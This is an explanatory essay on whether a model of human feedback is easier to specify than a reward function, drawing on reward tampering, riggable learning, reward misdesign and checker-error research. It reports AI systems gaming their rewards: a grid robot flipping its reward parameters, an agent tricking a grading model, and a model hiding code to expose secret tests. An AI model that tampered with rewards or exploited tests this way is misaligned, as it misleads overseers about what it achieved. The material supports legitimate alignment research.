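# Is It Easier to Specify a Model of Human Feedback than to Specify a Reward?

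## The claim that the burden of specification only moves

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that let an AI system work out its goal from what people say and do. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system, the *agent*, tries actions, receives a number for each outcome and gradually learns to make the total as large as it can. The rule that assigns these numbers is the *reward function*. The agent's behaviour follows from this rule whether or not the rule matches what anyone intended.

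Traditionally, a designer writes the reward function by hand. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe the usual process in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. The designer starts with a proxy, a simple rule that seems roughly right. In testing, the agent finds an easy behaviour that scores highly but that the designer never intended, so the designer adds a requirement and tests again. Reward learning is meant to avoid this cycle. The designer specifies how people's behaviour depends on what they want, and the system uses this to infer what they want from how they behave.

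Reward learning still requires somebody to specify a model of how people give feedback, and people are complicated. Critics therefore say that it only moves the burden of specification from the reward to the model of the person. The objection is strongest against designs that stop the agent from manipulating what it learns, because their guarantees depend on the designer deciding a lot before the agent starts.

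### Feedback and Bayes' rule

The *intended reward*, written Θ, is the reward function that would express what the user wants. Nobody observes Θ directly, and the user can't write it out. The system gets *feedback*, written D, which is anything it treats as evidence about Θ, such as an answer to a question, a choice between two options, a correction, or a demonstration of the task.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to go from evidence to a conclusion. It needs a *prior*, P(Θ), which gives the probability of each candidate reward before any feedback arrives. It also needs a *likelihood*, the probability of the feedback if a given candidate were the true one. Feedback depends on circumstances as well as on wants, so the likelihood has to include the situation S and the action A that the agent took just before. That makes it P(D | Θ, S, A), which is the *feedback model*. The result is the *posterior*,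 the probability of each candidate once the feedback is in:

$$P(\Theta \mid D, S, A) = \frac{P(D \mid \Theta, S, A)\,P(\Theta)}{\sum_{\Theta'} P(D \mid \Theta', S, A)\,P(\Theta')}$$

The numerator multiplies the candidate's prior probability by how well the candidate predicts what the user did. The denominator sums this product over all candidates, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The oldest version of this is inverse reinforcement learning, where the feedback is a record of someone acting. In an essay on its pitfalls, Steinhardt and Evans give the usual likelihood, in which the probability of an action is the probability that the best policy for the candidate reward would assign to it, usually with some noise added to allow for mistakes. The most common kind of noise, called Boltzmann rationality, makes better options more probable without making them certain. So even the textbook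 method contains a very simple feedback model, which assumes that people do roughly what is best for them.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work with a toy world small enough to write out in full. A robot moves on a grid that holds some rocks, some diamonds and a goal area, and it pushes objects by walking into them. Its reward at each moment is

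$$R = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

where each Θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended setting is +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

In their second version of the world, the robot starts with the two parameters set wrongly, so rocks are rewarded. The user corrects them if the robot walks past. But each parameter is also a tile on the grid, and its sign flips when the robot stands there. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays this world optimally sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function, and it happens because the robot's actions can change the parameters its reward depends on.

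Without the setting, the robot is uncertain between two candidate rewards. The diamond reward gives +1 for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock, and the rock reward reverses the signs. The robot's prior gives each reward a probability of one half. It can ask the user which she wants, and she answers correctly nine times in ten and misspeaks the tenth time. It can also ask a leading question, such as "You'd like the rocks, wouldn't you?", to which she says "rocks" nine times in ten whatever she wants, out of politeness or inattention. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) The whole feedback model fits in a table.

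| The user wants | Open question: she says "diamonds" | Open question: she says "rocks" | Leading question: she says "diamonds" | Leading question: she says "rocks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diamonds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| rocks | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the robot asks the open question and the answer is "diamonds", the diamond reward has weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the rock reward has weight 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the posterior for diamonds is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. A second, independent answer of "diamonds" raises the posterior to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99. Before the robot asked, fetching a diamond had an expected reward of zero, because +1 and −1 were equally likely. After one answer, the expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

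The critics are clearly right about a world this small. The intended reward consists of two signs, while the feedback model has eight entries, four of them independent. A designer who knew that the user wanted diamonds would have no good reason to write the table. The comparison becomes interesting only when the goal takes a long, complicated specification and the user's way of answering stays about the same.

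### Learning that the agent can't steer

Armstrong and colleagues ask when a process should count as learning about a reward, given that the agent is pursuing that reward at the same time. If the human's answers determine what the agent is rewarded for, the agent has an incentive to influence those answers.

In their setup, the agent and its surroundings produce a *history*, a sequence of actions and observations; a complete history is written h_n. An *environment* μ fully specifies how observations respond to actions, including how any people in it respond. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has a prior ξ over environments. A *learning process* ρ is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions, P(R | h_n, ρ). This definition is broad enough to include "Pursue whatever reward will be in this envelope in an hour," which is a bad learning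 process because the agent can write its own note and put it in the envelope. "Pursue whatever reward was in this envelope an hour ago" is much better, because the agent can only find out what the note said.

The envelope from an hour ago is the model for their definition. Let η be a rule that reads the reward off the environment, so that P(R | η, μ) is the probability that R is the right reward if the world is μ. The agent can't see μ, but it can update its beliefs about μ from the history. Combining the two gives their Equation (3):

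$$P(R \mid h_n, \eta, \xi) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

A learning process ρ is *uninfluenceable*, given the prior ξ, if for some η this formula gives the same probabilities as ρ for every reward and every history. This means the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can't change. Actions can still change how much the agent knows about those facts.

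A weaker property concerns averages. Let e_ρ(h_n) be the average of the reward functions that ρ considers possible after history h_n, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of e_ρ, looking ahead from any point, is the same whatever policy the agent follows from there:

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h_n) \quad \text{does not depend on the policy } \pi$$

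Here h_m is the history so far. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is *riggable*, and the agent can push what it "learns" towards a reward that is easier to obtain. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

The running example is a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. The child can ask either the mother or the father, who answers "banker" or "doctor", and that answer becomes the child's reward function. The banker reward is easier to satisfy and gives 10, while the doctor reward gives 1. There are four possible environments, one for each combination of the mother's and father's answers. The learning rule stays fixed, and only the prior changes.

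In one example, a child believes that the parents agree, with probability one half that both would say banker and one half that both would say doctor. The process is uninfluenceable because what the parents jointly think is already fixed, and asking either of them reveals it. The required η gives the banker reward probability 1 in the environment where both would say banker, and the doctor reward probability 1 in the environment where both would say doctor.

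Now suppose the child gives each of the four environments a probability of one quarter, so that the parents may disagree. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so the expected reward function is halfway between banker and doctor. The process is therefore unriggable, but it is still influenceable. Consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this environment is one of two equally likely ones, and the process gives the banker reward probability 1. An average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both are 1, so η must give the banker reward probability 1 in this environment. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", then by the same reasoning η must give the doctor reward probability 1 in the same environment. No η can do both. When the parents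 disagree, there is no fact for the child to discover, and the choice of whom to ask partly determines the answer.

Last, suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. The process is now riggable, since the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward turns out to apply. The child still asks her, because her answer yields 10 − 1 = 9 and the father's yields only 1, even though asking her is the worse choice under both the banker reward and the doctor reward.

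Unriggability stops the agent from shifting its expected goal, but the agent can still gain by manipulating the learning process, as a chess example from the same paper shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays White or Black, and normally the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards for a White win and a Black win without swapping the sides. The chance of getting the reward for a White win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent only has to lose, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

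Uninfluenceability rules this out, but it doesn't rule out a wrong η. For example, η could assign probability 1 to the rock reward in every environment. The resulting process satisfies the definition, because nothing the robot does can change its conclusion. But it is equivalent to a hand-written reward function, and the wrong one for a user who wants diamonds. So under the definition, the agent can't change how the reward depends on the facts, but the designer still has to specify that dependence.

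### Direct learning

The most natural way to specify the link between feedback and reward is what Everitt and colleagues call *direct learning*. The agent treats the intended reward as fixed but unknown, tries to maximise it, and uses Bayes' rule to learn about it from feedback. They count cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot helps a person whose reward it has to infer, as an example. At least in the idealised version, there is no reward setting in the world for the robot to change.

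In Equation (3), suppose there are two kinds of environment, one with a user who wants diamonds and one with a user who wants rocks, and η gives the diamond reward in the first and the rock reward in the second. The agent computes the remaining factor, P(μ | h_n, ξ), using Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of the user's answers in each kind of environment, as given in the table above. Armstrong and colleagues' formalism therefore already includes the feedback model, as part of μ.

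If the robot in the grid world knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to her at once, learns what she wants and then fetches it. It would give no weight to an untrustworthy source of information on the grid. Everitt and colleagues support this with a general result. They assume that the feedback doesn't change the state of the world, that it carries no information about how the world works beyond what the user wants, and that rewards don't depend on the feedback itself. Under these assumptions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward. They note that even this incentive could lead to harmful behavior, such as interrogating the user by force.

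A direct learner can't steer its own conclusions because a Bayesian agent can't plan to move its beliefs in one direction rather than another. Everitt and Hutter (2018) use this property in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. Before asking the open question, the robot expects to hear "diamonds" with probability one half, which would raise its belief in diamonds to 0.9, and "rocks" with probability one half, which would lower it to 0.1. The average is 0.5, the same as its starting belief. The leading question doesn't let the robot steer either. The user will probably say "rocks", but she is equally likely to say so whatever she wants, so the posterior is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5.

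Everitt and Hutter describe a similar leading question. A robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a question that will almost surely get the answer "paperclips". They remark that a more intelligent predictor of rewards would see through it. In our example, the robot can do so because of the table's two right-hand columns. Suppose the designer forgot those columns and had the robot read every answer as if it came from an open question. The robot wouldn't plan to exploit the leading question, since it would believe that the answer could go either way. But if it happened to ask, a user who wants diamonds would say "rocks" nine times in ten. The robot would then be 90 per cent sure that she wants rocks, even though it had applied Bayes' rule correctly, because its table was wrong.

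### What the designer has to write

The claim that the burden of specification only moves is central to the dispute, and Everitt and colleagues themselves raise it as a limitation of their proposal. They say that a direct learner's conclusions are highly sensitive to the prior and to the likelihood P(D | Θ, S, A). The designer must specify the likelihood, because nobody observes the intended reward or the rewards that follow from it, and so the agent can't learn the likelihood from data within the model.

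More data can't help. Suppose the user answers the open question a thousand times and says "diamonds" nine hundred times. The table fits these answers well if she wants diamonds. A table with the rows swapped, for a contrarian who names the opposite of what she wants nine times in ten, fits them equally well if she wants rocks. The two explanations assign the same probability to any given sequence of answers, so a million more answers wouldn't distinguish them. Fitting the table from data requires knowing what the user really wanted for at least some of the answers, which is what the table was supposed to reveal. A general theorem establishes that behaviour alone doesn't determine reward, so the problem isn't limited to contrarians.

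Steinhardt and Evans reach the same conclusion from a more realistic case. A video shows someone attacking a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence about what the pilot values depends on what went on in his head between the attack and the blow. If an algorithm uses an off-the-shelf program to label the actions in the video, an answer to that question is already built in, and the algorithm cannot learn a better one because it never observes the mental processes that connect rewards to actions.

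The words "within the model" leave open the possibility that somebody outside the model knows the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses examples of behaviour for which the true reward is known to train a network that predicts reward directly from behaviour, without an explicit model of the person. The designer then doesn't have to specify the likelihood for people who behave like those in the examples, but does have to assume that the user is one of them. Everitt and colleagues mention another approach, a counterfactual design in which the agent pursues the reward that the user would have set if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy.

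Armstrong and colleagues concede more generally in their conclusion that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while it runs. The designer of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including the meaning of ordinary words. If the process is "asking a parent", someone has to define "asking" and "parent". A leading question arguably doesn't count as asking, and it's unclear whether a stepfather or a recording of the mother's voice counts as a parent. The designer of the rocks-and-diamonds robot likewise has to define "user" and "says", and also "diamond", since both of the robot's candidate rewards count diamonds. The designer of a direct learner writes the list of candidate rewards as well as the feedback model, and if the intended reward isn't on the list, no feedback will lead the robot to it.

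This matters more for uninfluenceable learning than for cruder methods. A designer who can still rewrite the reward can fix a poor first draft later. Uninfluenceability, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, limits that freedom to protect against manipulation, so the designer must do more of the work before learning starts, when they know least about how the system will behave.

### A strong and a weak form of the claim

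The claim that the burden only moves can mean two things, and the sources that critics rely on don't all support the same one.

The strong form of the claim is that the feedback model is as hard to write as the reward function. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano comes closest to this view. He grants that the usual models of human error are simple, typically adding random noise to sensible choices, but argues that they don't describe people, whose decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He also finds it unclear what a "perfect" human would do. He doubts that a model of how humans fall short of their goals would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Yet an agent meant to do better than the people it learns from needs such an error model, because only that model identifies which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.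 He adds that standard machine learning won't supply it, because a more accurate predictor of behaviour also reproduces the mistakes.

Christiano's argument is serious, but it doesn't quite establish the strong form. He compares the error model with a full model of behaviour, whereas the designer chooses between a feedback model and a reward function. Reaching the strong form requires the further premise that a full model of behaviour is at least as hard to write as the reward for the task at hand. The strong form is most convincing for open-ended tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where this premise seems plausible, if only because writing either the model or the reward by hand looks hopeless. For driving from one place to another the premise seems false, and Christiano himself says that in sufficiently narrow domains a simple error model is roughly right and has so far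 been good enough.

In its weak form, the claim is only that something must still be specified, and that it may be easier to specify than the reward. Everitt and colleagues' remark about the likelihood makes this hard to deny, and researchers who build reward-learning systems mostly accept it. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, says that one could assume that people pursue their goals optimally, which is false, or program in exactly how they fall short, which nobody knows. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) lists biases that existing algorithms can handle one at a time, among them short-sightedness, attitudes to risk and mistaken beliefs about how the world works, and warns that assuming the wrong one can make performance arbitrarily bad. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that much of this work assumes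 the person's way of acting stays fixed over time. No choice of numbers in the table can describe a user who is still finding out how she feels about diamonds.

The two forms differ largely in how good the feedback model has to be. According to Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the true relationship between what people prefer and what they do is far more complex than any model in current use. If the model had to be exact, the critics would be right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* asks how accurate the model must be, and concedes that if small errors in it could cause catastrophic errors in the inferred reward, the framework would look doomed, since nobody will ever have a perfect model of people. The robot's table shows that some errors matter much more than others. A designer who writes 0.8 where the truth is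 0.9 gets a robot that is a little too unsure but still fetches the diamond on hearing "diamonds", while one who swaps the rows gets a robot that fetches rocks. The strong form is true only if it is hard to write a feedback model that is good enough, which is less obvious than that it is hard to write a correct one.

Defenders of reward learning can grant the weak form of the claim and still resist the strong one, for three reasons. First, the feedback model is *generic*, since how a person answers or corrects may vary less from task to task than what she wants, so one model could serve for many rewards. Second, it is *testable*, because a designer can check its predictions of what people will say and do against human data not used to fit it. Third, it is *correctable*, because the designer can leave parts of it uncertain and use evidence from many people and tasks to narrow them down together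 with the reward.

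## Writing the reward directly

Whether a feedback model is worth the trouble depends on how hard it is to write the reward by hand. Researchers have often written rewards by hand and published the results, so the difficulties are fairly well known.

### The procedure on the diamond robot

The designer starts by listing everything the user cares about that the agent could affect. For the robot, the list has two entries: diamonds in the goal area are good and rocks there are bad.

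The designer then has to turn each entry into something a program can measure. In the grid world this is trivial, because the simulator stores the type and position of every object. A physical robot has a camera, so the designer also needs software that recognises diamonds. The reward counts whatever that software labels a diamond, which may include glass beads.

The designer then has to choose the weights. With +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, delivering one of each is worth the same as delivering nothing. If the user would gladly accept a rock to get a diamond, the rock's weight should be closer to zero, say −0.3. The designer has to ask her about this trade-off or guess.

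Then the designer trains the robot and watches what it does. Suppose the first draft gave +1 whenever a diamond *entered* the goal area. The robot could push one diamond in and out twenty times and earn 20 points. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest a way to confirm such a loophole in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The designer changes the observed behaviour just enough to remove the bad part, then works out the reward for both versions. Here the better version, pushing the diamond in once and stopping, earns 1. Since the worse behaviour earns more, the fault is in the reward, and more training won't fix it. The designer changes the rule to count the diamonds in the goal area at the end of the run, and trains the robot again.

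Now suppose the user also has a flower bed, which the designer left off the list. To keep the robot from wasting time, the designer subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each step. The straight route to the goal takes 6 steps and flattens two flowers, while the detour around the bed takes 10 steps. Leaving flowers out has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero, so the written reward is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 for the straight route and 0.90 for the detour, and the robot walks through the flowers. If each flower is worth 0.5 to the user, the intended reward is still 0.90 for the detour but −0.06 for the straight route, so she would have been better off without the robot.

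One test run in this garden would reveal the problem, but a hundred runs in a garden without flowers wouldn't. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers tend to write rewards with particular training scenarios in mind.

### How well experts do it

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task was about as small as the diamond robot's. An agent on a grid has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward is four numbers, one for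 each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise was correct and easy to write, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it. But 97 per cent of the participants added hints, such as credit for not being thirsty, and 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy fails at the task in at least one layout of the grid. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards worked, compared with only 47 per cent when the two were in opposite corners.

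One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The agent maximises the total reward over the whole run, so the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink, collecting 0.3 over and over. The numbers look reasonable as ratings of the four situations, and most participants (83 per cent) rated situations in this way. Only about 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up.

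Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better under some standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task. Changing a single setting of the learning algorithm changed the ranking almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

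I wouldn't read the 53 per cent as an estimate for professional teams, since participants had an hour and one toy problem.

The study also leaves out deciding what counts as success, which is usually the hardest part, because the researchers had already done it. In published work, researchers also tend to mix the goal with advice on how to reach it, as the participants did. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers on autonomous driving they reviewed rewarded or penalised ways of driving as well as outcomes. One penalised changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

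Language models can now do much of the work of writing a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes candidate rewards as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most successful. It notes that these rewards typically far surpass human-written ones, but a high score doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. Among 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the two raters, both authors of the paper, found all nine unnatural. A scripted policy earned a comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards. In a simulated care task, a policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automation makes rewards easier to draft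 and revise, but somebody still has to notice that force matters and include it in the reward.

### Getting the weights right

Driving shows that the weights in a reward function can be hard to set even when everyone agrees on what it should include. Knox and colleagues could calculate total rewards for nine of the papers they studied in detail. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

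A simple example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points for progress and a crash costs 10. A car that crashes halfway has 50 − 10 = 40 points, and a parked car has none. Raising the penalty to 150 puts the two in the right order, since the crash now totals −100. But the reward may still tolerate far too much risk. To find out, Knox and colleagues look for the probability of success *p* at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

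$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here G is the total reward for a trip. With the numbers above, 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p), so p is one half. Under this reward, one crash for every completed trip, or one every 15 kilometres, is acceptable. For the limit to be one crash every 100,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be a million points.

Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could have crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old is estimated to and still been acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where road standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This helps the agent learn without changing the final goal, and it addresses an objection designers might raise, that a huge penalty teaches a beginner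 never to move.

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. This can expose a reward that makes a car drive in circles, but it is unlikely to lead designers to a million-point penalty while the simulated car still crashes every few kilometres. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks, and described some of those checks as impractical in such a complex domain.

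### What an omission can cost

The user lost two flowers in the flower bed example. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when leaving something out of the reward does much more harm. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the user's utility U rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. The designer's reward includes only some of them, and the robot keeps increasing that reward as far as it can.

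Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero:

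| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Written reward | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system helps, because revenue and engagement were too low. But it keeps moving resources towards them after the trade stops being worthwhile, and the user ends up worse off than at the start. A designer who stopped testing before the decline began would have seen only improvement.

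The general theorem is stronger. Under two conditions, fully optimising any incomplete reward eventually brings the user's utility below any given level, however low. First, for every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute guarantee this, given some technical assumptions. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The theorem also assumes that the reward never changes and that the robot pursues it to the limit.

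The flower bed doesn't meet the second condition, because the robot can't flatten more flowers than there are. An omission can therefore do only limited damage in a small, closed world, but a system with wide influence over things its designer forgot could do much more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two things that would help. If the robot could keep every omitted attribute unchanged, gains in the written reward would be real gains, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The designer can also keep updating the reward to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates. The result supports the usual cycle of testing and revising, which uninfluenceable learning restricts. But a direct learner can have the same problem, since its list of candidate rewards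 can also leave out flowers.

### Programs that check answers

In mathematics and programming, a designer can often replace the list with a single check. A program compares a language model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training on this reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most open reasoning models now rely on it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the method's errors.

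Checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. Tests for code more often accept wrong answers. For 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, an automated attacker found an incorrect solution that passed the tests. Even a formal proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author intended.

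The effect on training depends more on the kind of error than on how often it occurs. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a right one. If errors are random, a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so J = 0.7 and training still favours right answers but progresses more slowly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and the model still reached 72 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent without errors. Some models are much less robust, and one collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed.

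An error that the model can learn to trigger is far more harmful. When researchers planted a fault that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", the model got only 0.6 per cent of its answers right, compared with 85.6 per cent under a sound checker. Similar faults also occur by accident. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its outputs, which caused the language model grading them to make mistakes. The exploit stopped after the researchers added a check on style.

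*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, explains that training moves a system towards the cases its checker gets wrong, so such a repair can stop working after the next round of training. The diamond robot would face this problem too, since a recogniser that works on ordinary diamonds may fail on whatever the robot learns to put in front of its camera. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore recommends testing a checker on many unusual inputs before training begins.

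### Rubrics graded by a model

Medical advice has no answer key for a program to check responses against, so developers increasingly write a *rubric* for each question, a list of weighted criteria such as "tells the patient to see a doctor if the fever lasts". A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. This is close to the traditional procedure, which also uses a list and weights, except that a model does the measuring.

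In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models in this way with either a weak or a strong grader. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which a response had newly gained credit and measured the share of these credits that three leading models from different companies all rejected. With the weak grader on medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training, while with the strong grader it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A typical grading mistake was to give full credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion.

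Even with a better grader, a problem remained. The reference models preferred the trained model's responses when they used the rubric, but judges assessing overall quality without it preferred responses from the model before training. The trained model's responses had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Similarly, the system in the recommendation example reduced attributes missing from the reward to increase those it contained. These comparisons of responses are weaker evidence than the theorem, because the judges are themselves models and the link to particular criteria is only a correlation.

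*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that removing a random part of each rubric at every training step makes the reward harder to exploit. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best. However, dropout can't supply criteria that were missing from the original rubric.

### How often current models exploit their tests

Exploits are hard to count because someone has to recognise them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

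The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. These were evaluations rather than training, but a designer who used the same automatic scores as a reward would have rewarded the cheating.

Some later results look better. Transformer, a news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra cheated in 0.0 per cent of cases on an OpenAI test designed to tempt it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A faulty reward is less dangerous when the model doesn't exploit it, but the fault remains, and further training could teach the model to do so. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) makes exploits easier to count by planting known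 loopholes in its tasks, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This gives a reliable rate for the planted loopholes but doesn't show how many others exist.

### Where a reward is easy to write

A reward is easiest to write when a program can check for success and little else about the outcome matters. Examples include arithmetic, chess, proofs of a given formal statement, and counting diamonds in a simulated grid. The designer can test the reward on cases whose correct score is known. For such tasks, there is little reason to model how a person would judge the result.

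A reward for programming is harder to write, because tests cover only some of what a program might do and often don't measure whether anyone can maintain it. A robot that handles real diamonds needs a recogniser that stays accurate while the robot is trained on its output. Rewards for driving and medical advice are harder still, since the designer has to find everything that matters, measure it and decide how to trade one thing off against another.

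These are the tasks where a feedback model is most likely to be easier to specify than a reward. Knox and colleagues observe that people struggle to score whole drives consistently but can sometimes easily say which of two drives is better. A designer who learns from such comparisons doesn't have to choose the penalty for a crash, but does have to specify how people's choices depend on what they want.

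## Writing a feedback model

In the grid world, the designer wrote the feedback model as a table with one number for each possible answer. A table doesn't work when the person can demonstrate any of a thousand routes or type whatever she likes, so designers instead write a formula that computes the probability of any piece of feedback from the reward. Most use some version of the same formula, and using it means assuming several things about people that the designer may never have considered.

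### The Boltzmann model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice. The person picks an option c from a set of options C, and each option stands for something the robot could do. Let R_Θ(c) be the value of that behaviour if the intended reward is Θ. The probability of her choice is

$$P(c \mid \Theta, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_\Theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta R_\Theta(c'))}$$

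This is the Boltzmann model, and its constant β describes how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best one.

Suppose the user chooses between a diamond and a rock, and β = 1. If she wants diamonds, the diamond is worth +1 and the rock −1, so she picks the diamond with probability e / (e + e⁻¹) = 0.881. If she wants rocks, she picks the diamond with probability 0.119. The robot starts at 0.5, and each answer of "diamonds" multiplies the odds in favour of diamonds by e², or about 7.4. After three such answers the odds are 403 to 1, a probability of 0.998. (The figure of 0.9 in the original table corresponds to a β of about 1.1.)

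With only two options, the formula simplifies to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid \Theta) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R_\Theta(y_1) - R_\Theta(y_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Developers use this model to train language models from comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. A second network, the reward model, scores each response. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P for the chosen response, usually with β = 1. If the scores are +1 and −1 and the rater picks the higher-scoring response, the loss is 0.13. If she picks the other, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the score of her choice relative to the alternative. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that get high scores.

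Anyone who trains a language model this way has written a feedback model. It is one line long and stays the same whether the responses are recipes or legal advice, so it takes far less writing than a rubric for every question.

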